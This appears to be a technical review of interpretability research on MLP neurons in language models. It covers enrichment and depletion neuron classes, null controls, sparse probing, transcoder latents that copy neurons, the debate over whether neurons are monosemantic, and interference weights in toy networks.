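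| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | In between | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

In the conditional classes, the gate vector points in a different direction, so the neuron changes the strength of r only in certain contexts. For example, it might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the next word is likely to be a verb. Almost all the enrichment in OLMo-7B is conditional. In a proportional change neuron, the gate reads the direction that the neuron writes, while w_in determines how much the neuron writes and with which sign.

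Although w_gate and w_in are usually close to perpendicular, they can detect the same concept, since two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a third. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes a neuron more selective, because the neuron activates strongly only when both readings are large.

The cutoff of 0.5 is lenient, since at that cosine only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector. Few neurons come close to a cosine of 1 or −1. Gerstner and Schütze therefore suggest that enrichment neurons often write something related to what they read, such as "Dublin" after reading "Ireland".

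### One neuron of each kind

Neuron 4737 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B (layers are numbered 0 to 31) is an enrichment neuron for the word "review". Its output vector has a cosine of 0.71 with w_in and 0.50 with w_gate. It fires most strongly where "review" or a similar word comes next, for instance at the line break after an e-book's description, and it makes that word more likely.

Neuron 9634 in layer 31 is a depletion neuron for "again". Its w_in points towards "again", while w_gate and w_out point away from it. The cosine between w_in and w_out is −0.85. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a tool that sorts a neuron's activations on about 20 million tokens by the signs of its two readings. For this neuron, the tool reverses both w_in and w_out. This doesn't affect the neuron's behaviour, so the table keeps the original signs.

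| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Effect on "again" | Typical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Raises it | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Positive | Lowers it | The next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Raises it | "Again" is a plausible next word, as after "once" |
| Negative | Negative | Lowers it | No clear pattern |

The first row shows the behaviour we would expect from the weights. The stream points away from "again", and the neuron pushes it back towards "again". Because the cosine between w_gate and w_in is −0.72, the two readings would have the same sign only about a quarter of the time if x pointed in a random direction. On real text, however, both readings were often positive.

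In the third row, which contains the clearest examples, the neuron does the opposite of depletion. "Again" is already weakly present, the gate is slightly negative, and the neuron strengthens "again". These activations are small because Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would miss them. This is only one neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze chose it because its effect on particular words was unusually clear. Still, it shows that a neuron's class doesn't determine what it does on a given token.

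### The profile across layers

All 12 models have a similar overall profile. The median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

| Model | Layers | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | All 28 | 25% fall outside the orthogonal output class, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 to 11 | Up to 50% fall outside the orthogonal output class |
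| Yi-6B | 0 | 68% conditional enrichment |
| Yi-6B | 11 to 17 of 32 | About 25% conditional enrichment in each layer |
| OLMo-1B | 9 of 16 | 17% conditional depletion, the model's peak |

Enrichment in the early-middle layers is a large effect, with a quarter or more of the neurons above the cutoff in several models. The late shift towards depletion is weaker and is mostly a shift in the median. When the median is negative, more than half of a layer's neurons write partly against the direction they read, but most of them don't reach −0.5. The neurons that do are often conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers, as in OLMo-1B, while unconditional depletion neurons appear mainly in the last few layers.

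### What the cosines are compared with

Gerstner and Schütze used a fixed cosine cutoff of 0.5 and no null control. Random directions could not produce their counts. In OLMo-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the cosines of random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016, so 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero. The median is easier to distort, because shared large coordinates could shift all of a layer's cosines in the same direction.

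A better null keeps all of a layer's real vectors and shuffles which output vector belongs to which input vector. If the alignment came from shared coordinates, the shuffled pairs would be aligned too. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) ran this test in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, using models of 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters that they trained themselves. For each layer, they calculated the matrix J that describes how the MLP's output changes when its input changes slightly, then measured how closely J resembles its transpose. The resemblance increases when neurons write along the directions they read, with the same or opposite sign.

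In every training run, the trained pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffled pairings, while networks at initialisation scored within the shuffled range. The result also held for gated models, with a gap about a third as large. These results are strong evidence that training matches each neuron's output to its input. They don't directly validate the depth profile, because the score ignores the sign. According to Oh and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner and others does compare the cosines with those of mismatched pairs.

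### Enrichment in the weights, depletion on text

Oh and colleagues also checked whether the sign of the weights matches what neurons do on real text. For each neuron, they averaged its response to small changes in the residual stream and tested whether the neuron writes with or against the direction it responds to. In OLMo-1B's first layer, w_in and w_out point in opposing directions in only one neuron out of 200, so judging by the weights, nearly all of these neurons enrich. On text, however, all but one in 200 wrote against the direction they responded to.

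This happens because the Swish factor is negative when w_gate · x is slightly negative, so a neuron whose w_in and w_out point in similar directions then subtracts what it reads. For example, if w_gate · x is −1 on 95% of tokens and 3 on the other 5%, the Swish factor is −0.27 and 2.86 respectively, and averages −0.11. The neuron enriches strongly on a few tokens and depletes weakly on the rest, so on average it depletes. The cosine describes the rare strong activations, while Oh and colleagues' average also includes the frequent weak ones.

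During OLMo-1B's training, the share of early-layer neurons on which the two methods agreed fell from 80% to 17%, while the share with mostly closed gates rose from 18% to 84%. When Oh and colleagues removed the responses at negative gate values, agreement returned to 90–92% in every gated model they tested. In the middle layers, most of the depletion remained after this change.

Other studies suggest that negative activations matter. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that nearly half of the components that carry a prediction in gated models have negative activations, so ignoring the sign when reading their outputs gives the wrong tokens. It also reports that the first two layers erase the input token from the directions that represent tokens, which fits early depletion better than early enrichment. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes neurons in Pythia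 1.4B's second MLP whose most distinctive activity is in the negative range. This model has no gates, but its activation function can produce small negative outputs.

Models without gates have nearly the opposite weight profile. In GPT-2, the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons occur mostly in earlier layers. In Oh and colleagues' small ungated models, almost all neurons just before the middle of the network wrote against their input. The share that wrote with their input then rose to 25–50% in the second half. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are organised quite differently from ungated ones. Part of the difference may come from the method, though, because OLMo-1B's early layers look much more like those of an ungated model when neurons are measured by their responses to text.

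### Does early enrichment prepare factual recall?

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle neurons carry out a known step in factual recall. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that before a model retrieves a fact about a subject, its early layers add related concepts to the subject's representation. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) divides a model's computation into stages, including "feature engineering" in the early-middle layers and "residual sharpening" at the end. On this view, enrichment neurons add related concepts, and depletion neurons later remove those that don't help predict the next token.

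The layers match, and a few neurons fit the idea well. One neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fires on "Thailand" and writes towards "Thailand", "Buddha" and "Buddhist". Others in the same layer connect "Massachusetts" with "Boston" or "Ireland" with "Dublin". But Gerstner and Schütze did not choose these neurons systematically and examined most of them only briefly. The six neurons they studied in detail are all in the last four layers, where the enrichment neurons mostly repeat the word they read.

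Two other observations count against a simple version of the explanation. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, even though the MLPs have not yet built up any representation of the subject. There are then almost none until a second wave in the middle layers. GPT-2 can also recall facts without this arrangement of weights in its early layers, so a model doesn't seem to need it.

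An ablation would be a better test. If the hypothesis is right, switching off the conditional enrichment neurons at the subject's tokens should damage factual recall more than switching off equally active neurons from the same layers. Gerstner and Schütze planned ablations but did not run them for this paper, so their explanation rests on the weights, the layer numbers and a few examples.

### What this means for crowding

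If 20 neurons in the middle layers read a direction r and write it back, the write count for r at later layers rises by 20, as does the read count at earlier layers, but the number of features n stays the same. A high write count may therefore mean that many neurons maintain a feature that the network computed once. To distinguish maintaining a feature from introducing it, one could count the neurons that write along r but have neither input vector along it, since only they can introduce the feature where it was absent.

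Even neurons that read r may add a new feature. The conditional enrichment neuron for "well" that Gerstner and Schütze describe has a cosine of 0.60 between w_in and w_out, so 64% of its output's squared length lies outside the direction of w_in. That part could be a related feature, a second way of writing the same one, or noise. Only a neuron with a cosine near 1 clearly writes to an existing feature without adding a new one, and such neurons are rare.

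The cosine between w_in and w_out can also hide opposite effects. Suppose a neuron reads two perpendicular features a and b equally, and writes a and −b equally. Its w_in is (a + b)/√2 and its w_out is (a − b)/√2, so the cosine is 0. It counts as an orthogonal output neuron although it enriches a and depletes b. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* splits real output vectors into components that each promote a different group of tokens. Removing one component reduced the frequency of the tokens it promotes by 87 to 90%, while removing a different component of the same neuron raised the frequency of those tokens by 14 to 24%.

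Depletion neurons could reduce crowding both by removing interference directly and by removing features that later layers no longer need. Removing features would lower k, the number active at once. With random directions and d = 2,304, lowering k from 100 to 80 would reduce the typical interference from 0.21 to 0.19.

Removing interference is harder because the neuron has to distinguish a false reading from a real one. An ungated ReLU neuron that reads r and writes −r fires more strongly for larger readings, so it would reduce a real feature more than a small amount of interference. A conditional depletion neuron could do better if its gate detected contexts where r is usually absent. But its cosines would be the same whether it removed interference or a real feature.

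Gerstner and Schütze propose that the "again" neuron removes interference. It sometimes fires strongly when the residual stream points away from "again" in text that has nothing to do with the word. Overlapping directions could cause this, but the neuron could also be responding to several unrelated features.

| Interpretation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training matches a neuron's output to its input | Interventions during training, and comparison with shuffled pairs |
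| Neurons that write against their input affect predictions | Intervention on output vectors |
| Early enrichment neurons prepare factual recall | Weights, depth and selected examples |
| Late depletion neurons remove features that are no longer needed | Weights and depth |
| Depletion neurons remove interference | Activations of one neuron |

Oh and colleagues ran the interventions in the first two rows. They interrupted the training of their smallest models, shuffled the output vectors among the neurons of each layer and resumed training. Each neuron's output vector then moved partway back towards the one originally paired with its input vector, reaching cosines of 0.2 to 0.6, while the input vectors barely changed. After the three earlier interruptions, the final loss was within 0.004 nats of an uninterrupted run. The network therefore doesn't need the original pairing to predict well,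 even though training partly restores it.

In the other experiment, they reversed the output vectors of neurons that write against their input, and the model's predictions shifted towards common tokens. This would fit the idea that these neurons normally make predictions more specific. But reversing a vector disturbs the network more than removing it, and a damaged language model may simply predict frequent words.

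Oh and colleagues also traced where each neuron's output goes in their largest models. For about 70% of neurons, the output opposed the neuron's own input and had little direct effect on the predicted token, but neurons in later layers read it. About three fifths of the contribution predicted from the residual path remained after four layers, and about a fifth after twelve. A read count that weights every later layer equally will therefore overstate how many neurons receive much of a signal.

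## Whether a feature is one neuron or many

A neuron's vectors show what it reads and writes, but not whether it represents a feature alone or together with other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in 2023 with sparse probing, which tests how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a known concept.

A researcher collects texts with and without a concept, ranks a layer's neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two sets, and trains a classifier to detect the concept using only the top k neurons. If a classifier using one neuron scores nearly as well as one using eight, the feature may have its own neuron. If the score keeps improving as k grows, several neurons probably represent the feature together. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represented many features with small combinations of neurons, while some features in later layers had a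 dedicated neuron.

### Word pairs in early layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on newer models, using 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security". Half of the counterexamples contained only the first word and half only the second. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random counterexample. Guessing scores 0.5, and a neuron that responds to only one of the two words scores about 0.75.

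| Model, layer 0 | One neuron | Eight neurons | One transcoder latent | Eight latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.891 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

Results were similar in the next five layers. So in early layers, a word pair seems to be a feature that several neurons share and that a transcoder can represent with one latent.

But the AUC overstates how well single neurons represent the pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best single unit for each pair from the first six layers and checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the pair for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, it contained the pair for 21.7% of one transcoder's latents and 2.6% of another's, although the two transcoders had similar AUCs and differed mainly in their training objective.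 So part of the transcoder's advantage comes from its training.

Models with many more neurons may need fewer combinations. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Among the neurons of those small MLPs, the check succeeded for 20.1% of pairs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared single neurons with single latents on 113 classification tasks covering broader concepts, including sentiment, toxicity and factual recall. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight models, by between 0.011 and 0.071. They used the best layer for each task, so these scores don't show how the comparison changes with depth.

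### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried a method that, unlike probing, doesn't require a list of concepts. They took a trained transcoder and counted how many of its latents were copies of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents, suggesting that neurons are better units than their reputation implied.

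A latent matches a neuron when its encoder vector aligns with one of the neuron's two input directions, w_in + w_gate or w_in − w_gate, and its decoder vector aligns with the neuron's output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski set the cosine threshold for both at 0.6 or 0.7, far above what chance would produce. In most transcoders, the latents that passed formed a visibly separate cluster.

Both parts of the rule are necessary, because a latent can have an output vector similar to a neuron's and still respond to different text. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled latents whose output vector had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a neuron's, regardless of their input vectors, and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the latent fired. The median AUC was 0.998 for latents whose input cosine was also above 0.85, but only about 0.61 for those with an input cosine between 0.3 and 0.5.

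### The profile across layers

In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations that come from neuron-aligned latents rises from near zero in the earliest layers to more than half from the middle of the model onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the first and second halves of the model for each of 13 published transcoders, at a threshold of 0.7. The table shows nine of these transcoders.

| Model | Share of active latents, first half | Second half |
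|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

The share rose in 11 of the 13 transcoders, by widely varying amounts, and fell in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 1.7B. It exceeded half in the later layers of seven transcoders.

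These are shares of activations, and the shares of the dictionary are much smaller. With a threshold of 0.6, neuron-aligned latents two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B made up 9% of the dictionary and 64% of the activations. The average neuron-aligned latent fired about 12 times as often as the average other latent, excluding those that never fired. A researcher who samples latents at random from the dictionary would therefore mostly see ones that are not neuron-aligned.

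Attribution graphs, which trace the latents that contribute most to a particular prediction, show a similar pattern. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the ten most influential latents per token in Gemma 3 4B, neuron-aligned latents made up 13% of the latents kept in the first third of the layers, 24% in the middle third and 60% in the last. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the share was highest in the middle third.

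It is less clear why the early layers have so few. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons there may be more polysemantic, which would fit the probing results, but they also note that the early share depends on initialization. When they initialized a transcoder's encoder vectors near neurons' input directions at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 92% of the latents had an input cosine above 0.5 with some neuron after training, compared with 11% after random initialization.

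### How many neurons have a latent

A wider transcoder can copy more neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 32,000 to a million latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, keeping 64 latents active on each token. That layer has 10,240 neurons.

| Latents in the dictionary | Neurons whose output vector matches a latent's | Latents that match a neuron on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 8,100 |
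| 128,000 | 90% | 11,800 |
| 256,000 | 93% | 14,200 |
| 1 million | 93% | 11,500 |

The column that rises from 78% to 93% compares only output vectors, and those matches can be misleading, so the rise doesn't establish that nearly every neuron eventually gets its own latent. Each neuron counts as two possible targets, one for positive and one for negative activations, for a total of 20,480. The two-sided matches cover at most 40% of these targets in the narrowest dictionary, 69% in the 256,000-latent one, and 56% in the million-latent one.

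Coverage is also a poor guide to how many latents belong to each neuron. In a published transcoder for the same layer with 262,144 latents, a matched neuron typically had two latents, one for each sign, and the mean was 2.5. The number must be higher in Gemma 3 27B, because its transcoder at two-thirds depth had about 97,000 neuron-aligned latents for 21,504 neurons, an average of about 4.5 per neuron, or more than two for each sign. Counting these latents as separate features would count many neurons several times.

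But an unmatched neuron may still be a real unit of the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to imitate the one in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. This works as a control because the true units are known to be the original's neurons, and the copy has the same design and number of neurons. Only 72.6% of the original neurons reappeared in the copy at a threshold of 0.7. The share fell to 28.2% when they halved the copy's width and to 6.3% at a quarter of the width.

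The narrowest copy, at an eighth of the width, reproduced fewer than 1% of the neurons but explained about 85% of the variance. So a network can approximate a layer well without using the same neurons.

### Stability and local behaviour

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron-aligned latents may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the MLP. Part of their evidence comes from retraining a transcoder from a new random start. Neuron-aligned latents made up 78% of the latents that recurred in the 32,000-latent dictionary and 48% in the million-latent one.

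Those figures are for top-k transcoders. The result is quite different for JumpReLU transcoders, which make up most of the 13 published ones. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had 67,000 that recurred in a second run and only 13,000 that were neuron-aligned, so at least four-fifths of the recurring latents were not neuron-aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this but don't explain it. It seems to rule out the idea that only neuron-aligned latents recur, although those latents do nearly always recur.

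The two types of transcoder also differ in how far their latents move during training. In a top-k transcoder, the encoder vectors of the other latents still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values after training. This resembles the lazy learning that Korznikov and colleagues suspect in SAEs. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that were still firing at the end had moved far from their starting values, including those that didn't match a neuron.

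Another test compares the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, the matrices that describe how each one's output responds to small changes in its input at a given token. The score is the cosine similarity between the entries of the two matrices. The transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of one simple matrix per active latent, so subsets of latents can be scored separately. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, its neuron-aligned latents alone scored the same, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the MLP's strongest neurons, with no training, did as well as or better than the transcoder.

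This is good evidence that the other latents add little to the transcoder's approximation of the layer's local behaviour. But the comparison favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per neuron, and a latent that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. If twenty neurons together compute a feature, a single latent for it would only roughly match the sum of their terms. The test also does not cover larger changes to the input, since Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test faithfulness with interventions.

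A comparison on Gemma 3 4B measured how well neurons and transcoder latents preserve the model's predictions. Keeping only the strongest neurons at each layer worked badly. With a linear map trained to correct the output, the neurons gave predictions closer to the original model's than the transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without affecting predictions much. If the same is true of other dictionaries, a count of their latents would include many that make little difference to the model.

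A transcoder trained on an MLP with random weights would be a null control for all of these tests. An MLP's output is a sum of neuron contributions, so a transcoder may be able to imitate it efficiently by copying the strongest neurons, whether or not they represent anything. A high share of neuron-aligned latents in a random MLP would mean that the match mostly reflects the layer's architecture.

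### A feature made from three neurons

The arithmetic neurons of Llama 3.1 8B are a case where neurons and latents match. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and switching them off cut the model's accuracy on additions from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same subspace. Removing the latents' contributions cut accuracy to 31%. Of the 87 latents, 63 closely matched the neurons and had a clear effect on their own, while removing the other 24 changed almost nothing.

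The case of "red" looks more like superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for red. In layer 22, three neurons responded, and none of them was a neuron for "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the last to words that sound alike, such as "ted" and "teddy". One top-k transcoder had latents that fired most strongly only on the word "red". The output vector of one of these was close to

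0.68 × (red and transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + two smaller terms from neurons for similar word fragments

The combination had a cosine of 0.85 with the latent, compared with 0.73 for its largest neuron alone. So the combination identifies a feature that no single neuron isolates. But a different transcoder for the same layer had only latents that copied the three neurons, including their confusion of "red" with "transparent". One prompt can't show which transcoder is closer to what the model uses.

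Combinations like this may be common. When a latent fired in one transcoder for the layer, the neuron with weights closest to the latent's was among the 128 most active neurons 64% of the time. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among them 77% of the time. By chance, a single neuron would be among them about 1% of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether small groups of neurons define these latents, but the results were mixed.

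### Latents that write to later layers

A cross-layer transcoder is a variant in which each latent reads at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Each latent therefore has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured what share of the total squared length of these vectors belongs to later layers:

share = (squared lengths at later layers) / (squared lengths at all layers, including its own)

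In two published transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, latents whose encoders more closely matched a neuron sent a smaller share of their output to later layers. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer. Latents that matched no neuron generally sent more than 80% of their output to later layers. Late layers also had a distinct group of neuron-aligned latents that sent around 50%.

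A high share partly reflects the number of layers a latent can write to. If a latent wrote vectors of equal length to every available layer, its share would be 25/26, or 96%, at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, and 7/8, or 88%, at layer 18. Figures above 80% are therefore roughly what even spreading would produce, and they fall with depth simply because fewer layers remain. The correlations within a layer avoid this problem.

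Real neurons write only at their own layer. Later neurons may read that output and write more of the same, as enrichment neurons do. A latent that writes most of its output to later layers combines several such steps into one unit. This could be a fair summary of a feature that many layers maintain, or it could be a shortcut that produces the right totals without following the model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski lean towards the second view but call their evidence preliminary.

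### The Goodfire audits

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, and that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped make those examples famous as a co-author of early work on circuits in image models.

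The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. On this reading, the neuron responds to a shape that cat faces and car fronts share, not to two unrelated concepts.

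Cammarata calls the pattern behind most remaining cases recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts with one meaning and then gains others, each related to one it already has. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post by thezvi with long extracts from the essay, quotes the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated unless one knows the steps between them. Under superposition, a network would instead put unrelated features in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

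The distinction is hard to test. Features in superposition can also be related, like "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' network, so related meanings in one neuron don't rule out superposition. People are also good at finding something in common between two lists, so a null control would help. One could mix the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons and count how often the same auditors would attribute the mixture to a single function.

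The essay gives figures for two language models.

| Model | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Cammarata, working with newer AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audit of neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are unexplained |

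A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one function when positive and another when negative counts as two single-purpose poles. Cammarata also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters but leaves the details to a technical companion paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered the essay. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

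### Why 1.7% and 70% are not comparable

The two GPT-2 XL figures come from projects that addressed different questions, though they seem to show a fortyfold improvement on the same model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons in 2023 while at OpenAI.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation covered most of the neuron's behaviour at its strongest activations. That is 0.3% of the neurons, so the 1.7% figure, or about 5,200 neurons, presumably uses a lower cutoff.

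A neuron can have one main function and still fail this test. The explanation "detects pointed shapes" might be right without predicting how strongly the neuron responds to a particular fox, and a neuron with a few secondary responses would fail whenever the short explanation left them out. The explainer was also weaker, since OpenAI found that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. The 2026 figure comes from a more lenient test and better tools, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to each.

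The sample size is not a serious problem, since 500 neurons give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points around 70%. Comparing 1.7% with the 90% from Qwen3-32B would be even worse, because the 90% also comes from a different model and counts poles. thezvi makes the same point but still considers the work an important update.

### The dispute over "one job"

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda argues that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

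In the essay, Cammarata says that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because those meanings are similar to the network. This explains the definition but only partly answers the objection. If the network treats "diy" and "do it yourself" alike, later neurons should respond to them alike. One could check this by tracing what reads the neuron's output.

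Shabalin and Piotrowski offer different evidence on the loose definition. They showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked it which unit another passage came from. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Neuron-aligned latents also fire only about a third as often as the neurons they copy, so they leave out much of what those neurons do. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations could easily be accurate and still miss other meanings at lower strengths.

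Both sides could therefore be right about the facts, since most neurons may have one main function at high activation and several weaker ones at lower activation. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B suggests that weak activations sometimes matter, because its clearest examples were among its weakest activations. How much they matter is an empirical question.

Nanda also objects that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a full picture, Hindustan Times reports, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something harmful in combination with another. A neuron for pointed objects might mean one thing alone and another when a neuron for socks is also active. Even a perfect audit of single neurons would miss features that exist only as combinations, like "red" in Gemma 3 4B or the word pairs in early layers. The Goodfire percentages measure the share of neurons that have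 one meaning, not the share of features that are represented by one neuron.

### What single-purpose neurons imply for crowding

If the more optimistic reading is right and nearly every pole represents one feature, the MLP's activations would be close to the simplest case, with one feature for each sign of each neuron. That would still be up to two features per dimension of the activation space, arranged like the opposed pairs in the toy models. The two features would never interfere within one neuron's output, because the neuron can't be positive and negative at once.

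The residual stream is different because every neuron writes into the same dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each and a stream of 1,600 dimensions. By the middle of the model, 153,600 neurons have written to the stream. If 70% of them each represent a single feature, that makes about 107,500 single-feature neurons, or 67 per dimension. The stream could avoid superposition only if those neurons represented no more than 1,600 distinct features. A higher share of single-feature neurons therefore makes superposition in the stream more likely, unless many of them represent the same feature.

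Here each neuron could respond to only one feature while the neurons' output vectors overlap heavily. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes the reverse case, where neurons respond to several features although the features' vectors don't overlap.

Estimates of the number of features also depend on what counts as one feature. If the "iy" neuron represents one feature, the number of neurons is a reasonable first guess at n. If its three meanings are three features, and most neurons are like it, the estimate is three times as large. Shabalin and Piotrowski's recurring latents give an equally uncertain count. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a top-k transcoder with a width of 262,000 had about 21,000 recurring latents, and a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width had about 67,000, or 8 and 26 per dimension. These counts include duplicates and cover only what one MLP computes,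 so they are not estimates for the whole residual stream.

Interference limits how many features the residual stream can hold at one time. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat about 64 neurons per layer as active on each token. If each active neuron wrote a different feature of equal strength in a random direction, and nothing removed them, 1,088 features would be active after 17 layers. In the model's 2,560-dimensional stream, the typical interference would be √(1,088/2,560), or 0.65 of a feature's own strength, which is too much for reliable linear readouts. So at least some of these assumptions must be wrong. Many neurons may add to features that are already there, later layers may remove features, or a few of the active neurons may account for most of the effect.

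## Every connection in a one-layer language model

Overlap between features also affects the connections between them. Suppose one latent writes along a direction that a second latent reads. A third latent that reads a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to that one also receives 0.3 times the signal, even if the model has no use for the connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Counting by cosine threshold doesn't distinguish them from the connections the model uses, so it leaves open how many of the possible connections matter.

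### A planted circuit in 16 dimensions

Olah and colleagues started from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features and reconstructs it. The connections between features are the entries of WᵀW. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with strength 1 and to every other feature with strength 0. Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The connections from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both runs, but the connections between different features in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

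This network is too easy, because its real connections stand out by size. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had real and spurious connections of similar size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a more complicated circuit:

y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

The input x and the output y each have 128 features. A is a 128 × 128 matrix of connection strengths that is zero outside eight 16 × 16 blocks. Within the blocks, about one entry in ten is a random number between 0 and 1, and the rest are zero. That leaves about 205 nonzero connections out of 16,384. The network must pass everything through 16 dimensions, using one matrix to compress the input and another to expand it. The product of these two matrices gives the network's virtual weights, which would ideally match A.

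The trained network's real and spurious weights overlapped so heavily in size that no threshold can separate them. The overlap can be roughly explained by treating each virtual weight as the true strength plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the typical cosine between random directions in 16 dimensions.

| Threshold | Real connections that pass (of 205) | Spurious connections that pass (of 16,179) |
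|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 149 | 2,567 |
| 0.50 | 102 | 368 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 22 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.50, fewer than a quarter of the connections that pass are real. At 0.75, most are real, but the threshold removes nearly three quarters of the planted circuit.

The toy network is probably more crowded than a real layer. Each input feature is active 30% of the time, so about 38 are active at once in 16 dimensions. In a language model with 2,304 dimensions, even 100 active features would be far fewer per dimension.

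Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of the spurious part. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weights and an ideal set of connections, such as A. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. This definition is easier to apply to a language model, where nobody knows the ideal connections, but it requires a separate test for each weight.

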